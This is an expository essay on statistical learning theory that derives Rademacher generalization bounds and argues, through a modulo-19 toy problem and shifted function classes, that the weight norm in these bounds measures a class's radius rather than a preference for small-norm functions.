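# Norms, flexibility and generalization: what Rademacher bounds say about which functions to prefer

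## Training error, test error and the choice among functions

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central problem is when a rule that a computer infers from a finite sample will also hold for other cases. The field began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). Its best-known results are generalization bounds, inequalities that limit how much worse a learned function can do on new data than on the data that produced it. One family, the Rademacher bounds, derives this limit from how well a whole set of candidate functions can match random noise. For linear models, in which a list of numerical weights fixes each function, the usual Rademacher bound contains the norm (the length) of the longest weight vector in the set. Whether this means that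 functions with small weights are by nature easier to learn depends on what such a bound measures.

A toy problem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows most of the difficulty of choosing among functions. An unknown function maps the integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range. Arithmetic is modulo 19, so counting returns to 0 after 18. A learner has seen that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0.

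Most people would guess the function f₁(x) = x, which gives 0 at x = 0. The function f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which expands modulo 19 to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, gives 9 there. It also fits the data perfectly, because the product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. The two functions differ at every other input, so a learner who picks the wrong one will err on sixteen of the nineteen inputs. In all, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers at 0. This is an instance of the "no free lunch" results on learning without assumptions.

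### Errors and samples

A loss function scores a prediction against the right answer. In the toy problem, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A function's training error is its average loss on the m examples the learner has seen, and its test error is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Practitioners also use "test error" for the average loss on a held-out set, which estimates this expected loss. The generalization gap is test error minus training error.

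Suppose f₁ is the true function and all nineteen inputs are equally likely. Both candidates have a training error of 0, but f₂ has a test error of 16/19, or about 84%, so the gap between its test and training errors is also 16/19. f₂ is overfitting, which means that it does far better on the training data than on other inputs.

A function can have a small gap between training and test error and still have a large error, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explicitly note. The function that answers 0 to everything gets all three training examples wrong and would get eighteen of the nineteen inputs wrong, so its gap is −1/19. It is useless, even though it generalizes very well in the technical sense.

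The phrase "from the same source" refers to the theory's assumption that training examples and fresh examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, about which the learner knows nothing. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call this assumption rather strong. It is reasonable for handwritten digits, where a large collection from many writers is representative of future digits. It fails badly in drug discovery, where chemists know the properties of only a few compounds and chose those compounds deliberately. The guarantees below do not apply when the assumption fails.

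### Three classes of functions

Learning algorithms usually choose from a hypothesis class, a set of functions that the designer fixes in advance, rather than from all possible functions. One option in the toy problem is the class H₀ of all polynomials of degree at most three, which has 19⁴ = 130,321 members. The nineteen members that fit the data are the functions x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c running from 0 to 18. They give nineteen different answers at input 0, and likewise at every other unseen input, so a perfect fit from H₀ is no evidence about the value at 0. A perfect fit was guaranteed, because cubics can match any three outputs at any three inputs.

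The flexibility of a class is how many different labellings or noise patterns it can fit. The class H₁ of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, is much less flexible, with only 361 members. Lines can produce 361 of the 6,859 ways to assign outputs to three distinct inputs, or one in nineteen. If the outputs had been random, a line through all three would have been something of a coincidence, so the fit of f₁ looks like evidence.

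But f₂ belongs to a small class too. Let H₂ be the set of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, each a straight line plus the same fixed cubic. Like H₁, it has 361 members and can match one in nineteen of the possible labellings, and f₂ is the only function in it that fits the data. Any argument for f₁ based on the small size of H₁ therefore applies equally to f₂.

One objection to H₂ is that Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from f₂, which they had built using the observations. They concede this, and the objection has some force because a guarantee for a class holds only if the learner fixed the class before seeing the data. H₀ splits into 361 families like H₂, one for each choice of the two leading coefficients. Nineteen of them contain a perfect fit, and each fit gives a different value at 0. A learner who picks a family after seeing the data is in effect choosing from all of H₀,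 with its full flexibility.

That rules out choosing H₂ after seeing the data, but it does not rule out H₂ itself. Someone who had committed to H₂ beforehand, for whatever reason, would have the same guarantee as someone who had committed to H₁. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what makes H₂ feel tailored to the data when H₁ does not. Without the intuitive preference for straight lines, they argue, the situation is formally symmetric. Preferring low degree does not work as a general rule either. Their third function, f₃, is 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for the rest. It is easy to describe, yet the best straight line gets nine of its nineteen values wrong.

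A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Restricting the search to H₁ is one such bias, and restricting it to H₂ is another. The sizes of the two classes give no reason to prefer one over the other.

### What a small class guarantees

The argument that small classes do not overfit is short for finite classes, and this version follows *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). Suppose we fix one function before seeing any data. Its training error is an average of m independent losses, each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average differs from the test error by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²), which would be enough if we had only one function to consider.

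A learner, however, searches through many functions, and the search tends to turn up those whose training error happens to be flattering. The remedy is to demand that no function in the class be far off. The chance that at least one of them misses by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 2|H|exp(−2mε²), where |H| is the number of functions in the class. To keep this below δ it is enough to have

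m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

This is uniform convergence, which means that with enough data the gap is small for every function in the class at once. To keep every gap within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires 479 examples for H₁ or H₂ and 774 for H₀. These numbers are very large for a problem with nineteen inputs because the formula has to cover every possible distribution, including those with noisy labels. With three examples, it allows a gap larger than 1 even for the small classes, so it provides no guarantee.

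The number of functions is the only property of the class that enters the formula. Any other 361 functions, however contorted, would give the same result of 479 as the 361 straight lines.

Counting functions does not work for infinite classes, so theorists use a measure of flexibility instead, such as Rademacher complexity. Such measures still describe the class as a whole. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the theory offers a justification for simplicity in classes of hypotheses, not in single hypotheses. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, add that a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions and the guarantees will apply to it unchanged. H₂ is such a class, if cubics count as complicated.

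### Two ways to do badly

Under uniform convergence, the function with the lowest training error also has close to the lowest test error in the class. If training and test error differ by at most ε for every function, the chosen function's test error is at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the function with the lowest test error, which is at most ε above that function's test error. The chosen function's test error is therefore within 2ε of the lowest in the class.

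The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David splits the test error of the learned function into two parts. The approximation error is the test error of the best function in the class. The estimation error is the additional test error that results from the learner's failure to find that best function. A class underfits when its approximation error is high, so that even its best function does poorly. The split between approximation and estimation error resembles the better-known one between bias and variance, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that the two are not exactly the same.

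In the toy problem it is possible to work out the approximation error exactly. A function from H₂ minus a straight line is a cubic, and a cubic has at most three zeros modulo 19. So no member of H₂ can agree with f₁ at more than three inputs, and no straight line can agree with f₂ at more than three. With all inputs equally likely, this gives:

| Class | Functions | Labellings of three inputs it can fit, out of 6,859 | Approximation error if f₁ is true | Approximation error if f₂ is true |
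|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₀ (all cubics and below) | 130,321 | 6,859 | 0 | 0 |
| H₁ (straight lines) | 361 | 361 | 0 | 16/19 |
| H₂ (lines plus x³ − 4x²) | 361 | 361 | 16/19 | 0 |

Suppose again that f₁ is true and the learner returns f₂, which has a test error of 16/19. If the learner was searching H₀, all of that error is estimation error, because H₀ contains f₁ and the learner missed it. If it was searching H₂, all of it is approximation error, because no function in H₂ has a lower test error. The type of error therefore depends on which class the learner searched, even though the function it returned and the mistakes are the same.

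More data quickly fixes the problem with H₀, because a fourth distinct input leaves f₁ as the only cubic that fits. No amount of data fixes H₂, but with more data the learner can see that something is wrong. When f₁ supplies the labels, a member of H₂ can fit three distinct inputs perfectly only if those inputs add up to 4 modulo 19, as 4, 8 and 11 do. This is true of 51 of the 969 possible triples. No member of H₂ fits four distinct inputs perfectly, and as examples accumulate, the lowest training error available in H₂ rises towards 16/19. Sterkenburg and colleagues count this as a benefit of uniform convergence in its own right: if the chosen class is a bad one, the learner will probably be able to tell from the training error.

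Uniform convergence cannot determine beforehand which small class to use. It protects against overfitting but, as Ebtekar and colleagues stress, not against underfitting. Protection against underfitting has to come from some knowledge or assumption about the problem.

### Where the norm comes in

We can't sensibly define a norm modulo 19, because −4 and 15 are the same number, but we can with ordinary real numbers. The usual (Euclidean) norm of a weight vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a polynomial's coefficients are its weights, f₁ has norm 1. Over the real numbers, the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) expands to x³ − 23x² + 165x − 352, which has a norm of about 389. Both functions still pass through the three observed points. A learner that prefers small norms would pick f₁ over this cubic, and most people would think that a good choice.

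Norms are also used to restrict the size of a function class. A class of functions with real weights is infinite, so its size has to be restricted in some way other than by counting. The common way is to admit only weight vectors whose norm is below some limit. This limit makes the class less flexible and also selects functions close to zero, so there are two explanations of why it helps.

On the norm-based account, learned functions generalize because their norm is small. Low-norm functions are easier to learn than high-norm ones, and a bound that contains the norm reflects this.

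Ebtekar and colleagues defend the flexibility-based account, in which a generalization guarantee depends only on how flexible the class of functions is, not on which functions it contains. On this account, a limit on the norm helps because it keeps the class small, and an equally small class of high-norm functions would have the same guarantee.

The question that divides them is whether a small norm counts in a function's favour once the flexibility of the class is held fixed.

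## How a Rademacher bound is derived and what it guarantees

To compare norms at equal flexibility, we need a measure of flexibility that works for infinite classes. One such measure is Rademacher complexity, which scores how well the functions in a class can match random noise on a set of examples.

Take a sample of m examples, z₁ to zₘ, and toss a fair coin for each one. This gives random signs σ₁ to σₘ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a class F of real-valued functions, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

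R̂(F) = average over σ of [ sup over f in F of (1/m)(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₘf(zₘ)) ].

The sum is large when f is positive where the coin gave +1 and negative where it gave −1. The supremum, "sup", is the largest value that any function in F achieves, or the limit that the values approach if no function achieves it. The outer average is over all 2ᵐ outcomes of the coin tosses. The expected Rademacher complexity, R(F), is the average of R̂(F) over samples of size m from the source.

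*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses a slightly different definition, with an absolute value around the sum and an extra factor of 2. According to *Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2025), the version without the absolute value is now more common because it makes some properties neater.

### Some easy cases

A class that contains only one function has complexity 0, because there is no other function to choose and the sum is as likely to take any value as its negative, so it averages to 0. If the definition took the absolute value of the sum, the complexity would be a small positive number instead.

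The class of all functions with values +1 and −1 is at the other extreme. If the m inputs are distinct, then however the coins land, some function in the class matches them exactly, so the complexity is 1.

An intermediate case is the class of threshold functions on the real line, which are −1 below some cut-off and +1 from there on. On three points in increasing order, they can produce the patterns +++, −++, −−+ and −−−. When the coins show one of these four patterns, the best threshold function matches it perfectly and scores 1. For each of the other four patterns, the best threshold function gets two signs right and one wrong, and scores 1/3. The complexity is the average score over all eight patterns, 2/3.

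If a function takes only the values ±1, its score is 1 minus twice the fraction of signs it gets wrong. The complexity therefore measures how low a training error the class can reach, on average, when the labels are set by coin tosses.

For N functions with values between −1 and 1, there is a general limit, known as Massart's lemma:

R̂(F) ≤ √(2 ln N / m).

Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* proves the lemma by using exponentials to bound a maximum by a sum. For one function f, let X be the signed sum σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₘf(zₘ). For any t > 0, the average of exp(tX) is at most exp(t²m/2), because X is a sum of m independent terms with mean zero and size at most 1. The exponential of t times the largest X is at most the sum of exp(tX) over all N functions, and the average of that sum is at most N exp(t²m/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the average of the largest X by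 (ln N)/t + tm/2. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives √(2m ln N), and dividing by m gives the lemma.

For N = 361, the size of the two small classes in the toy problem, and m = 1,000, the limit is about 0.109. This means that the best of 361 classifiers with values ±1 gets at least 44.5% of a thousand coin tosses wrong on average, which is little better than guessing.

*Undergraduate Capacity Control* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, describes an experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson that measured something like this in 80 students. Each student studied a list of words or computer-generated shapes with labels A and B that the experimenters had assigned at random. After distracting arithmetic, the student labelled the same items again from memory. With five items, nine out of ten participants offered spurious rules, such as whether the word contains the letter T. With forty,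 about half believed that the labels were random. The students fitted random labels better on words than on shapes. When the labels later followed a real rule, students who had seen 40 words also made more errors on new items than those who had seen 40 shapes. The analogy is imperfect because the experiment recorded the fit each student happened to find, whereas the definition requires the best fit available.

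### From noise to the generalization gap

It is not obvious why a score for fitting noise should limit the gap between training and test error on real data. As with finite classes, Hoeffding's inequality alone does not bound this gap, because the learner picks its function after seeing the sample. Nagarajan (2021) points out in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that the inequality does not rule out every sample being misleading for the function the learner picks using it.

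The proof therefore studies the worst gap in the whole class. Write L(h) for the test error of a function h and L̂(h) for its training error, and let

Φ = sup over h in H of [L(h) − L̂(h)].

The gap is at most Φ for any function the learner returns. Because Φ depends on the sample, it is random, and the proof first bounds its expected value.

The first step replaces the test error, an average over an unknown distribution, with an average over examples. Imagine a second sample of m examples from the same source, which exists only in the proof and goes by the name of "ghost sample". Let L′(h) be the error of h on it. The average of L′(h) over all ghost samples is L(h). So for a given training sample, Φ is the best value that a single h can achieve on average over ghost samples. Letting h depend on the ghost sample can only increase this value. Hence

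average of Φ ≤ average of sup over h in H of [L′(h) − L̂(h)].

The right-hand side is how much better some function in the class can do on one sample than on another of the same size. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, remarks that this quantity is meaningful in itself and could have been the starting point.

The second step, symmetrization, introduces the coin tosses. The difference L′(h) − L̂(h) is an average of m terms, each of which is the loss on a ghost example minus the loss on the corresponding training example. Swapping the two examples reverses the sign of the term, and because both are independent draws from the same distribution, the swapped samples are just as likely as the originals. We can therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it, which multiplies the i-th term by σᵢ, without changing the expectation over the samples.

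Now split the signed sum into a part with the ghost examples and a part with the training examples. The supremum of the whole is at most the supremum of one part plus the supremum of the other. Reversing all the signs makes no difference to fair coins, so both parts have the same average. That average is R(G), where G is the loss class: the set of functions that map an example to the loss of some h in H on it. The result is

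average of Φ ≤ 2R(G).

The factor of 2 comes from the split. Ebtekar and colleagues mention that a reverse argument, "desymmetrization", gives a closely related lower bound with a slightly more complicated form. Rademacher complexity therefore tracks the size of the worst gap, up to constants and a correction term.

### From the average to a single sample

A learner has only one sample, and Φ might be far above its average on that sample. McDiarmid's inequality implies that this is unlikely. If a quantity depends on m independent inputs and moves by at most c when any one of them changes, it exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(mc²)).

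With losses between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes every training error by at most 1/m, so Φ also changes by at most 1/m. Setting the probability equal to δ gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2R(G) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For m = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.039.

R(G) still depends on the unknown distribution, but a second use of McDiarmid's inequality lets us replace it with the empirical complexity R̂(G), which also changes by at most 1/m when one example changes. This substitution increases the last term to 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), or 0.129 in the same example. A learner can in principle calculate everything in this second version from the training data, but, as Mohri notes, the calculation is usually hard because each set of coin tosses requires a new search for the best-fitting function. Bartlett and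 Mendelson show that a single set of tosses is enough for an estimate. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and m = 1,000, the estimate is within 0.09 of the expected complexity with 95% confidence, but even one exact search can be infeasible for an interesting class.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) checks the whole proof in the proof assistant Lean, from symmetrization to the high-probability bound. Its version uses the absolute value, so it limits the gap in both directions. For an uncountable class, the proof also needs some continuity in the functions' parameters, a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit. Without it, the worst gap may not have a well-defined probability distribution.

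### How the labels drop out

The bound so far contains the complexity of the losses, R̂(G), but we want a bound in terms of the complexity of the functions, R̂(H). The contraction lemma, usually credited to Talagrand, relates the two. If changing a prediction by some amount never changes the loss by more than K times that amount, then R̂(G) ≤ K·R̂(H). The logistic loss, a common choice for training classifiers, has K = 1.

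The proof handles one example at a time. Averaging over the first coin leaves a supremum over two functions, h and h′, that contains the difference between their losses on the first example. This difference is at most K times the distance between their predictions. Swapping h and h′ leaves the other terms unchanged, so we may assume that h has the larger prediction and drop the absolute value from the distance. The result is the expression we would get if the first loss were K times the prediction. Repeating the argument for each example replaces every loss with K times the prediction.

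For classifiers with values ±1 and a loss of 1 for each mistake, there is an exact result. If the true label is y, the loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2, which is 0 when h(x) = y and 1 otherwise. Insert this into the definition of R̂(G). The constant 1/2 multiplies only the coins and averages to zero. What remains is half the average of the supremum of

(1/m) Σ (−σᵢyᵢ) h(xᵢ).

Since yᵢ is either +1 or −1, the product −σᵢyᵢ is just another fair coin toss. The labels therefore have no effect, and R̂(G) = R̂(H)/2. The half cancels the factor of 2 from symmetrization, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

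L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The labels now enter the bound only through the training error. The complexity term is the same whether the labels are correct or scrambled, which matters for experiments in which neural networks fit random labels. If a class can fit every labeling of the sample, its empirical complexity is 1. The bound is then consistent with any test error, even when the labels are correct and the learned function predicts well.

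For 361 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the last two terms of the Rademacher bound add up to about 0.147 at 95% confidence. The counting formula for finite classes gives a smaller value, 0.069. Rademacher complexity is more useful when the class is infinite, or when many of its functions give similar outputs on the data.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

An infinite class of classifiers can produce at most 2ᵐ different labellings of m examples, and often produces far fewer. The complexity depends only on these labellings, so Massart's lemma still holds if N is the number of labellings instead of the number of functions. The three-point example had infinitely many threshold functions but only four labellings. Threshold functions produce m + 1 labellings of m points, so for m = 1,000 the lemma limits the complexity to about 0.118.

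The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, summarizes how this number grows. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold functions have VC dimension 1 because they shatter any single point but no pair, since they can't give + to the left point and − to the right one. Classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3, and those with a flat boundary in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, classifiers that label x by the sign of sin(ωx) have a single parameter, ω, but an infinite VC dimension.

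By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension d can produce at most

(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d)

labellings of m points. For m ≥ d, this is no more than (em/d)ᵈ, where e is about 2.718. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, draws out the consequence: the number of labellings grows exponentially up to m = d and only polynomially after that. Straight lines in the plane can label 1,000 points in at most about 167 million ways, out of roughly 10³⁰¹. Massart's lemma then limits their Rademacher complexity to about 0.195.

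The VC dimension applies to classifiers and depends on the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity also applies to real-valued functions, and it depends on the points that actually occur. If a source produces only ten distinct inputs, a class of binary classifiers can label a sample from it in at most 1,024 ways. With m = 1,000, the Rademacher complexity of the class is then at most 0.118, even if its VC dimension is infinite. Bartlett and Mendelson showed that Rademacher bounds are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better.

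### What the bound does and does not promise

The Rademacher bound holds for every function in the class simultaneously, so it covers the output of any algorithm that chooses from the class, whether the algorithm minimizes the training error, stops early or picks a function arbitrarily. As with finite classes, the class must be fixed before the data are seen, and the examples must be drawn independently from one source.

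*Undergraduate Capacity Control* points out that this generality has a drawback, since a particular learning procedure may overfit much less than the worst function in its class. A large bound therefore doesn't prove that the gap is large. Ebtekar and colleagues list problems, including some in high-dimensional linear regression, where learning succeeds even though uniform convergence fails.

The bound also does not guarantee a low training error. A class with a single classifier has complexity 0, so its bound is very tight even if that classifier gets half the training examples wrong.

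The bound does not rank functions that fit the training data equally well, because its complexity and confidence terms are the same for every function in the class. This is the most important point for the dispute about norms. If two of the 361 classifiers each get 5% of the 1,000 training examples wrong, the bound limits the test error of both to 19.7%, even if one is a simple rule and the other is a complicated set of exceptions.

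It does not favour classes of natural-looking functions either. In the three-point example, reversing every threshold function's answer at the middle point turns the patterns +++, −++, −−+ and −−− into +−+, −−+, −++ and −+−. No threshold function can produce +−+ or −+−, but the complexity is still 2/3, because reversing the answers at a point has the same effect as reversing that point's coin flip, and a reversed fair coin is still fair. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that reversing all the classifiers' answers on any fixed set of inputs also leaves the VC dimension unchanged. They conclude that no binary classifier is "inherently simple" as far as these guarantees are concerned.

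## Why the norm in the bound measures a radius

Linear models are the standard example of an infinite class whose Rademacher complexity we can bound by hand. A linear model turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its feature vector, and predicts the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, the sum of the features each multiplied by its weight in w. The features can be the input's coordinates, or the powers 1, x, x² and x³ if the model is a cubic polynomial. Kernel methods allow infinitely many features by working only with inner products between feature vectors. The derivation of the bound uses only lengths and inner products, so it covers all of these models.

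### The usual derivation

Let W be the set of weight vectors available to the learner, and H the class of functions they define. For one round of coin tosses, the score of a weight vector w is

(1/m) Σ σᵢ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ = (1/m) ⟨w, s⟩, where s = σ₁φ(x₁) + … + σₘφ(xₘ).

The vector s is the end point of a random walk that takes one step per example, forwards or backwards along that example's feature vector.

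By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨w, s⟩ is at most ‖w‖·‖s‖, where ‖·‖ denotes the norm. If B is the largest norm in W, no weight vector can score more than B‖s‖/m. It remains to bound the average length of the walk. Jensen's inequality implies that the average of ‖s‖ is at most the square root of the average of ‖s‖². Expanding ‖s‖² gives a term σᵢσⱼ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)⟩ for every pair of examples. When i and j differ, σᵢσⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the term averages to zero. Only the squared norms of the feature vectors are left. If C is the typical (root-mean-square) feature norm, the walk has an average length of at most C√m, and therefore

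R(H) ≤ BC/√m.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. An earlier argument for the same problem in Sutherland's notes approximates the class by a finite set of functions, and its bound has an extra factor of √(d log m) for d weights and m examples. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, that factor is about 96.

For the class of all weight vectors with norm at most B, the bound is close to the true complexity. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact because the class contains a vector of norm B in the direction of s. The Jensen step is exact if the feature vectors are orthogonal and equally long, since s then has the same length for every choice of signs. If all the feature vectors are identical, the true complexity is still about 80% of the bound. The complexity of this class therefore grows in proportion to B.

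### Why it seems to favour small norms

This bound makes the norm-based account tempting. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the theory almost looks as if it had a built-in inductive bias towards low-norm functions.

Work on neural networks supports this reading. In the 1990s, Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, studied layered networks in which the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most A. For a network with ℓ layers and n inputs, the error on new examples exceeds an error estimate from the training data by at most an amount of order (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √((log n)/m), where c is a constant. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. Bartlett suggested that it might explain why networks often succeed with far fewer training examples than weights, and that it supported weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights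 small. He repeated in the subtitle of the journal version, *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks* (1998), that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) suggested that an implicit preference for small norms might be central to deep learning. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) extended the linear bound to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their bound for d layers replaces B with the product of the layers' norms, multiplied by 2^(d−1). They also defined the complexity of a single function as the smallest norm of any weights that compute it, which makes the norm look like a property of the function itself.

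These theorems are correct, but they concern classes that contain every network up to some weight limit. Each such class includes the zero function and expands outwards from it as the limit rises. The largest norm and the flexibility of the class therefore increase together, and the theorems can't show which one causes the larger gap. To separate their effects, we need a class of high-norm functions that is no more flexible than a class of low-norm ones.

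### Moving a class without changing its complexity

Such classes are easy to construct. Take any class H and any fixed function f, and let H + f be the class that results from adding f to every member of H. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the two classes have the same Rademacher complexity, a result they take from an exercise in Bach's 2024 textbook. The proof only requires writing out the definition:

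m·R̂(H + f) = average of sup over h in H of [Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) + Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)]

= average of [sup over h in H of Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)] + average of Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)

= m·R̂(H) + 0.

The sum with f does not depend on h, so it can be taken out of the supremum. It averages to zero because a fair coin toss decides whether each f(xᵢ) is added or subtracted. In any one round of tosses, f may match the signs well or badly, but it changes every function's score by the same amount, so it adds no flexibility to the class. This holds for any class H and any fixed function f, including neural networks.

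Sutherland reaches the same conclusion from a more general rule. If we form a new class by adding each member of one class to each member of another, its complexity is the sum of the two complexities, and a class with a single function has complexity 0.

The older definition, with an absolute value around the sum, does not have this property. For m = 10,000, it gives the class that contains only the constant function 100 a complexity of about 0.8 instead of 0. Telgarsky's notes explain that taking the absolute value is equivalent to adding the negative of every function to the class. The class then contains both 100 and −100, so it is more flexible. The bound on the generalization gap holds without the absolute value, so this extra term is avoidable.

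### From the largest norm to the radius

For a linear model, shifting the class by a linear function means moving the set W by a fixed vector w₀. Since the move leaves the complexity unchanged, we may subtract any w₀ we like before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The largest norm ‖w‖ then becomes the largest distance ‖w − w₀‖, and the best choice of w₀ gives

R(H) ≤ (C/√m) · (smallest over w₀ of the largest ‖w − w₀‖ in W).

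The quantity in brackets is the radius of the smallest ball that contains W. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the apparent preference for low norms is an artifact of the original proof, which measures distances from zero when it could have used another point. Zero is the best choice when W is a ball around zero, so the difference between norm and radius is easy to miss.

The difference can be very large. Suppose that all feature vectors have norm 1 and m = 10,000:

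| Set of weight vectors | Largest norm | Radius | Bound from the largest norm | Bound from the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 around zero | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ball of radius 1 around a vector of norm 100 | 101 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Ball of radius 101 around zero | 101 | 101 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Every vector in the second set has a norm of at least 99, yet the set has the same complexity as the first. The second and third sets have the same largest norm, but the third is 101 times as complex. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, symmetrization bounds the average worst gap by twice these values. For the second set, the original bound is 2.02, which is larger than any possible gap, while the centred bound is 0.02.

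The same comparison works for f₁ and the real cubic of norm 389 that passes through the same three points. One class contains all polynomials of degree at most three whose coefficients lie within distance 1 of those of f₁, and the other contains all those within distance 1 of the cubic's. The largest norms are 2 and about 390, but the two classes have the same Rademacher complexity on every sample. A learner who prefers the class around f₁ therefore needs a reason other than Rademacher complexity. One option is to penalize each function's norm, which expresses a preference among functions rather than a fact about the size of a class.

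The radius gives only an upper bound on flexibility. If the feature vectors point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a complexity of about 0.01 for m = 10,000. A line segment of length 2 has the same radius, but its complexity is only about 0.00025, because its members differ along a single direction and most feature vectors have only a small component in that direction.

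### The same result for classifiers

Adding functions makes little sense for classifiers that output 0 or 1, but exclusive-or can replace addition. It returns 0 if two outputs agree and 1 if they differ. Taking the exclusive-or of each classifier h in H with a fixed classifier f flips h's output wherever f is 1 and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

We have already seen that such reversals leave the VC dimension unchanged. On a given set of k points, each classifier produces a pattern of k zeros and ones. A reversal flips the same positions in every pattern, so different patterns remain different and the number of patterns stays the same. The new class therefore produces all 2ᵏ patterns exactly when the old one does.

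For example, let f(x) be 1 if the whole-number part of x is prime and 0 otherwise. Combining the threshold functions with f gives classifiers that switch their answer around every prime. Few people would call these classifiers simple, but their VC dimension is still 1.

This result is less likely to be an artifact of one upper bound, because in binary classification the VC dimension appears in both upper and lower bounds on the number of examples a learner needs in the worst case. The threshold functions and their prime-number versions are therefore about equally hard to learn in the worst case, for a learner who knows which class to use.

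With more than two labels, we can apply a separate permutation of the labels at each input. The Natarajan dimension, one of two multiclass counterparts of the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which we can pick two different labels per input so that functions in the class produce every combination of those labels. A permutation keeps different labels different, so it doesn't change this dimension. The DS dimension, the other counterpart, is also unchanged because it too depends only on which labels agree and which differ at each input.

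The two small classes H₁ and H₂ in the toy problem are an example of this. H₂ is H₁ with x³ − 4x² added to every function. At each input, this adds a fixed number modulo 19, which permutes the nineteen possible outputs. Both classes have Natarajan dimension 2, because their members can take any values at two inputs, and those two values determine the rest.

### What a shift does not preserve

Unlike shifting a class of functions, scaling it changes its complexity. If we multiply every function by 100, the complexity also grows by a factor of 100, because the differences between functions grow. A limit on the norm therefore restricts the flexibility of a ball around zero. But a classifier that uses only the sign of a prediction gives the same answers if all its weights double, so *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) considers norms relative to the margin, the amount by which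 the correct answer's score exceeds the highest other score.

The shift's effect on the losses depends on whether the labels shift too. Suppose that predictions and labels both lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is the squared difference. Changing a prediction then changes the loss by at most four times as much, so the contraction lemma applies with K = 4. If we add 100 to every prediction but not to the labels, K rises to 204 and every training error rises to at least 9,604. The range of the losses also grows, which increases the bound's confidence term. If we add 100 to the labels as well, every loss returns to its original value, so the training errors, test errors and gaps between them do too.

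Shifting the class without changing it in any other way can also make the losses less complex. Suppose a class's predictions lie between −1 and 1, and we add 100 to each before classifying by sign. Every function then labels every input "+", so the loss class contains only one function and has complexity 0. The shifted class can't overfit, but it gets every negative example wrong.

Some refined bounds depend on where the target lies relative to the class. Local Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures only the part of the class near its best function, where a successful learner is likely to end up, and can give bounds that shrink faster than 1/√m. Moving H alone may change which function is best and how many others are close to it, but neither changes if the target moves with H. Zero therefore has no special status in these bounds either.

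### Moving the weights of a network

The shift result holds for neural networks if we add the same function to every network's output. But bounds for networks usually contain the norms of the weights, and adding a fixed amount to the weights does not add a fixed function to the output.

For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer, u and v, has output uvx on input x. If we add 100 to v, the output becomes uvx + 100ux, and the extra term depends on u. Suppose that u can be anything from −1 to 1 and v can be anything within 1 of its centre. If v is centred at 0, the slope uv ranges from −1 to 1. If v is centred at 100, the slope ranges from −101 to 101, and the class is 101 times as complex because shifting v has scaled the effect of u.

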